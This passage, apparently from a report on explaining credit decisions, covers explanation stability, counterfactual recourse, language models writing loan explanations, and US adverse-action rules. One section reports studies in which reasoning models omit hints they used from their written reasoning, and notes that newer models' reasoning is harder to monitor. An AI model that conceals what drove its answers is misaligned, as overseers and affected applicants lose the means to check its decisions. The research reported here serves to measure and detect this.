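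Defaults are usually rare, which makes explanations less stable. A study by Chen and others, cited by Lumadjeng and colleagues, found that LIME and SHAP explanations of credit scores became less stable as defaulters made up a smaller share of borrowers. A likely reason is that the model has few defaults to learn from. If 0.25% of borrowers default, 10,000 past loans contain only 25 defaults, and replacing a handful of them could change what the model learns. A validator should therefore run the stability tests at the bank's real default rate, even if the developers balanced the data for training.

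Stability doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. The vendor's tool that always lists late payments first would give the same answer under every seed and after every retraining. But knowing how stable a faithful explanation is can make it more useful. Günther and colleagues, whose theorems show that explanations of unrestricted models can be uninformative, suggest accompanying an explanation with information about its stability or the model's.

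### Asking a different method

Many data scientists check an explanation by running another explanation method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 22 said they almost always used several methods. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether their scores were positive or negative. They gave little weight to the size of the scores, which are on different scales.

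Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest compares the top k inputs in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts an input only if it also has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if its score has the same sign in both. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order.

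When the refused applicant is compared with someone who has no adverse factors, the Shapley values rank late payment first, then high debts, then short history. When the comparison is with someone whose only adverse factor is a late payment, the order is high debts, short history, late payment. For the top two inputs, feature agreement is ½ and rank agreement is 0. The two explanations put only one of the three pairs of inputs in the same order, so pairwise agreement is ⅓. By these measures the explanations disagree badly, although both are faithful to the network.

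The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients, on tables, text and images. For a network trained on a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a table of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs. On news articles, where each word was an input, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.

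These numbers overstate how often an explanation is false, because the methods measure different things. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, sometimes as much as they did about networks. For logistic regression, a gradient on the log-odds scale gives the weights, which are the same for every applicant, while integrated gradients also takes account of how far each applicant is from the reference. The choice between the two depends on the specific question being asked.

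When explanations conflict, people often choose between them for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the pair, they chose it about two thirds of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible, which may not be faithful to the model.

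The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or do not know how to, comes from only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The broader finding, that different methods tend to give widely different results, has lasted better, and Günther and colleagues still treated it as established in November 2026.

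Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they share the same assumptions. In tests by Blattner and Spiess, the SHAP set-ups that ranked inputs by positive scores agreed on 1.8 of the four inputs on average for complex models. Grouping related inputs, such as measures of late payment, removed much of the remaining disagreement. But these set-ups were all versions of SHAP, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

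*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may spare staff some confusion, but agreement becomes less useful as a test of an explanation because the developers have trained the model to produce that agreement.

### Data with known answers

Researchers can also test explanations on artificial data, where they decide which inputs cause default. At Spain's central bank, Alonso and Carbó (2022) did this in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*. They generated loan data in which they controlled the importance of each input, then trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict default. They explained the models with SHAP and with permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become. They then compared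 each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking.

SHAP was generally more accurate than permutation importance, especially for boosted trees, but the results varied considerably with the dataset and the model. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the inputs in their artificial data were only weakly correlated. Both methods treat inputs as independent, so they would probably be less accurate on real loan files. The study tested only global rankings, and a method that ranks inputs well overall may still explain an individual refusal badly.

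The test can also penalize a faithful explanation, because the researchers know what drives default in the data but not what the model has learned. Suppose they make default depend only on debts and late payments, but the network mistakenly learns to use credit history as well. An explanation that faithfully mentioned credit history would score worse than one that left it out. Alonso and Carbó reduce this risk by tuning their models to predict well, and they examine how the models' accuracy affects the accuracy of the explanations.

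A validator can avoid the problem by testing the method on a model with a known formula, such as the example network. This exposes clear errors, such as a positive score for an input that is not in the formula. The validator still has no correct attribution to compare with, because the formula does not determine how to divide the hidden unit's 10 points between high debts and the late payment.

Bordt and colleagues argue that this is true of complicated models in general, because there is no mathematically unique figure for how much each input contributed. Tests can rule out unreasonable methods, but they cannot show which of two reasonable explanations is "more correct". The researchers compare the problem to sorting data into clusters, where there may be several sensible groupings and no true one.

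Explanation tools therefore have to be judged by comparison. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that lenders can evaluate tools without knowing the true explanation, by comparing them with each other and with objective benchmarks such as random inputs. This works well for rejecting bad tools, but Blattner and Spiess add that it cannot confirm that a tool has identified the most important inputs.

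Narrowing the question helps more. If a validator asks which facts were enough for the refusal, regardless of the rest of the file, the example has one correct answer: high debts together with a late payment. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on the two kinds of applicant who have both, which gives 24% and 26%. A bank that decides in advance which question its explanations must answer can set a definite standard for passing. With many inputs, it would have to check a sample of cases instead of all of them.

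### When the explainer has something to gain

The importance of the remaining ambiguity depends on who chooses the explanation. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer's interests conflict with the recipient's. A developer looking for faults in a model can run five methods and learn something from each. If the methods disagree, the developer loses some time but may discover a problem.

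When a refused applicant may want to contest the decision, the setting is adversarial. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference, and it has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading. But Bordt and colleagues' argument applies even to an honest bank, because the bank can choose among several defensible explanations and the applicant will see only one.

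Some researchers conclude that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. Access to the program code and training data would let the examiner catch a badly implemented method, but it would not show which explanation is correct.

This advice is persuasive for an examiner who wants to know whether a model discriminates. It is less helpful to applicants, who cannot run the model and need some explanation. Calling explanations useless once an examiner has access to the model also seems too strong, because the examiner may need to check whether the reasons applicants received were true. The tests described here can check this at least in part, for example by showing that changing an input cited as a reason has no effect.

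The bank employs its validators, but their job is to find its mistakes. They can limit the bank's choices by insisting that it settle the method, the reference and the question before anyone sees the results, and that it record every later change. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to leave less room for such choices, but knew of no research testing those models in an adversarial setting.

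## Telling people what would have changed the decision

A bank can rerun its model on a refused application and tell the applicant which changes would have led to a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people these counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. They wanted the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result later, and argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that telling people how much a change in their data would have altered the result may be a sufficient explanation.

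For the applicant whom the example bank refused at 26%, with a cut-off of 15%, the single changes work out as follows.

| Change to the application | Chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 10% | lend |
| Debts no longer high | 12% | lend |
| Longer credit history | 24% | refuse |

Either of the top two changes is a counterfactual explanation by itself. The longer history is not, because the bank would still refuse.

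An attribution does not show which changes would have reversed the decision. When the refused applicant is compared with an approved applicant whose only adverse factor was a late payment, the refused applicant's late payment gets a Shapley value of 0 because both people have one, yet removing it would reverse the decision. The short history gets 2 points, although the applicant would still be refused without it.

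Wachter and colleagues likewise call counterfactuals and simple local models such as LIME's "generally incomparable". In their example, the score follows a wavy curve with one input, and somebody wants a score of −10 or lower. A straight line fitted to the curve near that person's input predicts that an input of −2.5 would achieve this, but the true score there is 91.5. A counterfactual search finds an input that works, though it would be little use to someone who wanted to know how the score responds to small changes.

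### Finding the smallest change

The counterfactual search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the application x, looking for an altered version x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer. The different results can serve as alternatives.

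The choice of d matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and asked what would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, ordinary squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as small. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend

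d(x, x′) = sum over inputs of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values from the median. With this measure, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

But a distance of this kind depends on how much people vary, and is a poor measure of how hard a change is. Suppose 40% of the example bank's applicants have high debts and 20% have a late payment. The MAD of both columns is then zero, so the bank has to divide by something else. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. That puts the debts at a distance of 2.0 and the late payment at 2.5, so the bank would tell the applicant about the debts. If the two percentages were swapped,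 it would mention the late payment instead, even though the applicant's own situation hadn't changed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, include this reliance on the training data among the assumptions that people easily overlook.

Another of those assumptions is that the model is monotonic. In the "humped" debt model described earlier, the chance of default peaks at 20% when debts are 30% of income, then falls to 15% when they reach 40%. With the same cut-off of 15%, an applicant with debts at 35% of income would be refused, and the nearest approved application has more debt. Limiting the search to values that occur in the data, as Wachter and colleagues do in one experiment, would not prevent this, but a monotonic model would.

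### Changes a person can make

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of telling a 55-year-old that the lender would have approved someone of 50 or younger. As advice this is useless. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a decision by altering inputs they can act on. They look for the action a that minimises

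cost(a), provided that f(x + a) is an approval and a belongs to A(x)

where A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. Age is fixed, education can only increase, and nobody can hold half a credit card. For a linear model such as logistic regression, a standard solver either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists. The proof is valuable because a search that merely fails to find an action may have missed one. Ustun and colleagues concede that applying their method to a local approximation of a network would not give this proof.

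"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" tested several logistic regressions on records of 30,000 credit-card customers. Varying a penalty that removes inputs from the model barely affected accuracy, but some versions left people with no route to approval because they used an input recording whether a customer had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults could restore a route. The paper also used a second dataset to train one model with people under 35 and one without. When the training data left them out, the median young adult had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 when it included them. Developers who look only at accuracy would miss both problems.

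Restricting the search to actionable inputs can hide discrimination. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race as well as their exam scores, which revealed that the network used race. A search that held race fixed would have returned only a higher exam score. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores it. A bank could run both searches, using the unrestricted one to look for unlawful influences and the restricted one for advice.

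### One change brings others

Even an actionable change to one input usually changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval.

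Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions and calculate their consequences with a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact depends on others. For 50 people in German credit data whom a model had marked as risky, advice taken directly from counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort to follow than advice from this method with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. Advice that ignores consequences can also fail. For example, someone who changes jobs to raise their income may lose the long employment record that the model also rewards.

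But lenders rarely know the causal equations. Karimi and colleagues assumed a diagram of causes and estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) works with probabilities instead of assuming that the equations are known. Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out, partly because one use of a counterfactual is to find mistakes in the file. If a clerk recorded a late payment that never happened, correcting the entry changes nothing else about the applicant, so the simple calculation is right. The defence is much weaker for somebody planning what to do over the next year.

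### Choosing among true answers

The refused applicant has two equally valid counterfactuals, and the bank decides which to send. One would prompt the applicant to pay off debts, and the other to wait until the late payment is more than a year old. With hundreds of inputs, there may be thousands of valid counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues object that explanations that highlight only a few inputs give the decision-maker unchecked power over what people see.

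Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Ustun and colleagues propose a "flipset", a list of the easiest actions for different combinations of inputs. Their program finds one action, excludes that combination and searches again. Even a long list can mislead if it omits inputs that must stay the same, because an applicant following the advice may unknowingly change one. A lender can name those inputs, or recommend a somewhat larger change to leave a margin.

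Applicants may also read too much into a true counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a counterfactual seems to suggest that similar changes would also alter the decision for other applicants with a similar background. This may be false for a complex model.

### Advice that expires

By the time an applicant has paid off a debt, the bank may have retrained its model. Suppose the new version of the example network adds 6 points for a short history instead of 2. An applicant who reduced their debts now scores 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, and the bank refuses again. If the same applicant had instead waited for the late payment to lapse, the score would be 14 and the bank would lend. The original explanations did not show which advice would still work after the model was retrained.

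*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) measured how often advice on changing a decision stopped working, using bail data that had changed over time. The share that failed ranged from none for a boosted-tree model to 96.6% for logistic regression, so using a model that people can read does not prevent the problem.

Kostrzewa and Zięba ran a more controlled test, using small networks and four datasets, including FICO's home-equity data. They generated counterfactuals for people with adverse predictions, then checked them against 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had a different random start or different layers, and others were trained on resampled data.

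| Method, on the home-equity data | Advice still valid | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Nearly half of the standard advice failed after retraining, although even the most disruptive kind of retraining changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions across the four datasets. This is probably because a search for the smallest change stops just inside the approved region, where a slight shift in the boundary can turn an approval back into a rejection. RobX chooses a point further inside, and its balanced setting requires changes more than twice as large. BetaRCE checks each suggestion against a collection of retrained models.

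APΔS, which tests suggestions against small random changes to the weights, seems to offer a good trade-off on these data, but only 58.5% of its suggestions remained valid on breast cancer data. The benchmark also did not account for whether a person could carry out the changes, so the methods might rank differently by the real effort required of applicants.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This moves the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which may have to lend to someone its newer model would refuse. Such a promise would suit the example bank's late payment, which lapses within a year.

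### Whether recipients find it useful

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises earlier user studies in which people generally found counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important inputs, especially after an unfavourable decision. But a counterfactual that did not suit the recipient's needs could be worse than a list. People also preferred personal plans to generic ones, and letting them rule out certain changes helped more than asking them to rank inputs by priority.

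Mathematical distance is a poor guide to which advice will suit a person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of advising someone with only a high-school diploma to get a master's degree, which may count as a small change. In its main study, 41 people spent two days judging advice in realistic credit scenarios. The resulting model of their choices has one stage for whether advice is acceptable at all and another for how close it is to the person's current situation, weighted by personal preference.

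These findings concern what people prefer and think they could do. They are weaker evidence that recipients would later get a loan or repay it.

### Gaming the score

Lenders reasonably worry that applicants will use such advice to improve their scores without becoming better borrowers. For applicants in German credit data, the flipsets of Ustun and colleagues included getting a telephone as well as borrowing less. A refused applicant at the example bank could move a card balance into a relative's name, which would lower the applicant's recorded debts without making the household better able to repay.

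Wachter and colleagues reply that a limited number of counterfactuals reveals less about a model than full disclosure would. Ustun and colleagues add that US credit bureaus already offer simulators that show people how to change their scores. Neither reply addresses the risk that applicants may end up with loans they cannot repay. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest offering only actions likely to improve repayment as well as the score.

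*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives applicants a further reason to want that filter. If many people follow advice that raises their scores without improving the outcome the model predicts, the input they changed stops predicting that outcome, and a refitted model no longer rewards it. The paper simulated this with college admissions data and a model that predicted first-year grades. After the model was refitted on data that included people who had followed standard counterfactual advice, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not fall for people whose advice targeted only causes of good grades. The simulation assumed that superficial changes take less effort, so the standard methods always recommended them, and real advice would probably be more mixed.

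To apply the filter, a lender needs to know which inputs cause repayment rather than merely correlate with it, and a model trained only to predict default does not show this. Some cases are still easy to judge, such as paying off debt, which plausibly makes default less likely, and buying a telephone, which does not. If buying a telephone can turn a refusal into a loan, the lender would do better to remove that input from the model than to keep the advice secret.

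## When a language model decides or writes the explanation

Attributions and counterfactuals are numbers or altered data, which somebody has to turn into sentences. Large language models, networks trained to predict and produce text, can do this in seconds. A lender could also have a language model read an application, recommend a decision and explain its own recommendation. The evidence on how well language models work differs greatly between these two uses.

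### Putting an attribution into words

Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2011. For 500 borrowers, they gave each language model a ranking of the 24 inputs, taken from a logistic regression's weights or a boosted-tree model's SHAP values, and told it to return the list in the same order. Only one of the 3,000 replies contained an error, where Claude wrote "2 Months" instead of "2 Years" in the name of an input that counts missed payments.

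This was a test of copying, and the instructions did not allow prose. A letter to an applicant has to contain more than a ranking, such as whether each factor raised or lowered the risk, and the extra content can be wrong. For example, a language model could easily mistake a late payment's Shapley value for how many points the score would fall without it. Geng and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the language model is given the borrower's data with a deliberately shuffled ranking. That would show whether its output follows the attribution or general patterns in what people write about credit.

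In another test, the language models saw the borrower's data and the predicted chance of default, but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important inputs. Random picks from the 24 inputs would be right about 17% of the time.

| Share of the top four inputs named correctly | Logistic regression | Same, with two examples | Boosted trees | Same, with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
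| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on logistic regression. This may be partly because the ranking they had to match measured contributions from zero, which can make them large for an input such as a FICO score that is never near zero. Worked examples helped, but even GPT-4-turbo got all four inputs right for only 13 of the 500 borrowers with logistic regression and 3 with boosted trees.

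These language models are old by late 2026 standards. Newer ones might guess better, but they would still be guessing, because a borrower's data and score do not reveal how the credit model works. For an applicant with all three adverse factors, the example bank's network gives 26%. The formula 4 + 2D + 6L + 14H, in which the short history matters most, also gives 26%. Knowledge of lending would not show which of the two the bank had used. To do better, a language model needs either a finished attribution or the ability to run the credit model on altered applications. If a letter only has to name a few standard factors, staff can avoid the risk of invented claims by writing the sentences in advance.

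### Deciding and explaining together

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) used a language model both to decide mortgage applications and to explain the decisions. Their system, LEXMA, is built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It reads a US mortgage application that a template has turned into a paragraph, then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a decision to approve or deny, in that order. The data are 2024 applications that lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, with 41 inputs each. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications.

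In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 had produced for 30,000 applications. In the second, it generated several complete answers for each of 15,000 more applications and got a reward of 1 for each answer whose decision matched the lender's. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely, along with the reasoning and explanations in them. The last stage used 1,000 applications to adjust the tone of messages to applicants, rewarding polite phrases and a reading level no higher than eighth grade.

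LEXMA therefore learned to predict lenders' decisions rather than whether borrowers would repay. Its explanations at best describe how to imitate those decisions, including any bad ones.

| System | Correct decisions | Lenders' approvals it approved | Lenders' denials it denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 63% | 64% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 64% | 63% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 99% | 1% |
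| LEXMA, writing to applicants | 83% | 97% | 39% |
| LEXMA, writing to loan officers | 85% | 89% | 71% |
| XGBoost | 88% | 91% | 76% |

The last column is an estimate derived from the study's other figures. The rows for GPT-5 and the untrained model use the prompt for loan officers. Both models were right less often than approving everyone, which would be right about 75% of the time. Logistic regression approved nearly everyone, which suggests a badly placed cut-off more than a weak model.

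The two LEXMA rows indicate that training the model's tone changed its decisions. Cheng and colleagues trained the tone separately to avoid this, and they report that the decisions stayed essentially the same. Their summary measure, F1, stayed at 0.893 for messages to applicants, but it combines two quantities that moved in opposite directions. The share of the model's approvals that lenders had also approved fell from 90% to 83%, while the share of lenders' approvals that the model approved rose from 89% to 97%. Together these changes imply that tone training raised the model's approval rate from about 75% to 88%. The version that writes to loan officers and the version that writes to applicants would therefore reach different decisions on at least one application in eight. A bank that used the first to decide and the second to write the letters would send approval letters to some applicants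 it had refused.

Three experienced loan professionals preferred LEXMA's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and online participants did so in 418 of 536. These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They may also reflect the accuracy of the decisions, since the untrained model was wrong more than a third of the time and readers are unlikely to rate a justification of a wrong decision highly.

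Cheng and colleagues argue that the explanation is tied to the decision because the model writes the explanation first. The order may help, but the model still has the application and its earlier reasoning as inputs when it produces the decision, so the decision can depend on facts that the explanation omits. The researchers removed the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but the sample application they print includes the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which could affect a decision without appearing in the explanation. A validator could test for this by changing that figure and running the model again. The validator could also replace the explanation with one that supports the opposite decision, to see whether the decision changes to match.

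### Why written reasoning can differ from the computation

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. To choose each one, it passes all the text so far through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. That text includes any reasoning the model has already written, so the reasoning can affect the answer, and the model may need it to solve a hard problem. But the layers also process the original question directly, and nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on the written reasoning. Training doesn't necessarily force this either. If it rewards only the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the reasoning before it was accurate.

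How much the written steps affect the model's answer therefore has to be measured. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

Other researchers plant an influence and look for it in the reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added a suggested answer to some questions, and in other tests arranged the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern of position. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presents a later study by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions and calculated

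mention rate = cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested how often models mention a hint in their reasoning when they have used it to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is no evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

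Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that contained one. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These results are much better than those of 2025. However, a keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a loan officer or applicant would see.

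The exact rates are uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates also vary with the type of hint. In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured on exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on loan applications.

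Even a model that mentioned every hint could give incomplete reasons. In these experiments the researchers know of one influence because they planted it, but a loan application contains dozens of facts that might matter, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will affect the decision. The newest models may also write down less of what they compute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

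Asking the model about itself does not solve this problem. To test whether language models can detect their own internal states, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a network's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Factors other than introspection could explain much of the apparent success, although Shiller could not test the models most likely to introspect, because only their developers can examine their internal activity in enough detail.

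### Reading the network's internal activity

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input, instead of relying on what it writes. Individual units can be hard to interpret because one unit may respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A group of features or units that work together to produce some behaviour is called a circuit.

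If this worked completely, a validator could trace a refusal from the facts in the application, through the features, to the output. In practice the dictionary has gaps, and somebody still has to work out what each feature represents. Lindsey reports that it has been difficult to explain a network's mechanisms completely. Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled units. In an image network with an improved design, Cammarata found 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. The essay, from the company Goodfire, presents its argument as a working hypothesis, and labelling the units is not enough to explain an individual output.

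Translating activations into ordinary text has made faster progress. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, V, turns a set of activations h into a written description. The other, R, tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training minimises

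average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means rebuilding them perfectly, the trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions can reveal things that the model did not write. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples with English prompts but replies still in a foreign language. The researchers also tested whether a description captured something that affects the output. When the model was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme in a poem, they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the network. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

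However, the training objective only requires a description to help the second copy rebuild the numbers, so the description need not be true. Anthropic explains that researchers cannot check a description's accuracy directly because they do not know what the activations encode. Some errors are obvious, as when the model reads a text about a royal dynasty and the description names a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are invented, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

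In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed another technique, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words and can expose reasoning that does not appear in the output. They also found that these concepts make up a small part of the network's activity, and that a much larger part is automatic processing. If a credit decision depended on the automatic processing, a list of the concepts would omit the reason for the decision.

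### The reason for one refusal

None of this research yet gives a dependable reason for a single credit decision. A translation that gets the theme right might describe an applicant as short of income but add a missed payment that is not in the file, an error the applicant would need to contest. Even if the description were accurate, finding "low income" in the activations would not show that low income caused the refusal. To test that, researchers would have to change that part of the activations and see whether the decision changed. All these tools also need access to the network's activations, which a bank that rents a language model from a vendor usually will not have.

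Translations of a model's activity into text could still help validators decide what to test. They sometimes mention a person's gender or occupation when the input text only implies it. If the translations for a mortgage model kept mentioning the applicant's sex, the bank could rewrite the application without the clues and see whether the decision changed. US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so a bank won't find a list of such tests there.

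The result of the rerun is better evidence than either the translation or the model's own explanation, because it comes from the system that made the decision. A lender can test a language model that recommends refusals in the same way as any other opaque model. But language models usually choose each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same application may be approved on one run and denied on the next. Cheng and colleagues removed the randomness from LEXMA's decisions but not from GPT-5's, because GPT-5's interface did not allow it at the time. With such a model, a lender would have to run both the original and the altered application many times before it could tell an applicant that a particular fact made the difference.

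## Giving reasons to a refused applicant in the United States

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give that person reasons, or explain how to get them, whatever kind of model it used. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the act to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and added the duty to give reasons.

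The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that now writes the detailed rules. Its policy statement *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites court decisions and a Senate report on the purposes of the duty to explain refusals. The duty is meant to make lenders less willing to discriminate, because they know they will have to give reasons, and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit.

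### What the notice must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets out the detailed rules for the adverse action notice. A lender must give this notice when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. After receiving a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards is not enough, so the example bank could not simply write that the applicant's estimated risk was above 15%.

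The CFPB's official interpretations, in *Comment for 1002.9*, require the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors in that system and must disclose every principal reason among them, even when its connection with repayment will puzzle the applicant, as with "age of automobile". The interpretations don't fix the number of reasons, but they advise that more than four are unlikely to help. They set no threshold for how much a factor must contribute to count as principal.

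Regulation B also includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusal. A lender that ticks the closest item does not comply if that item is not the factor it used.

The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With an unconstrained model, this can leave the applicant worse off than no explanation would. Under the "humped" debt model described earlier, a notice giving "ratio of debts to income" as the reason would be lawful and accurate, but it would probably prompt the applicant to pay off a little debt, which could raise the predicted risk.

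When a lender uses both a model and a loan officer to assess applications, the reasons for a refusal must come from the part of the process the applicant failed. If the lender refuses the application because of the model's score, it names factors from the model. If the application passes the model but a loan officer refuses it, the lender names factors the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file must name the bankruptcy.

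### Why the credit score's key factors are not enough

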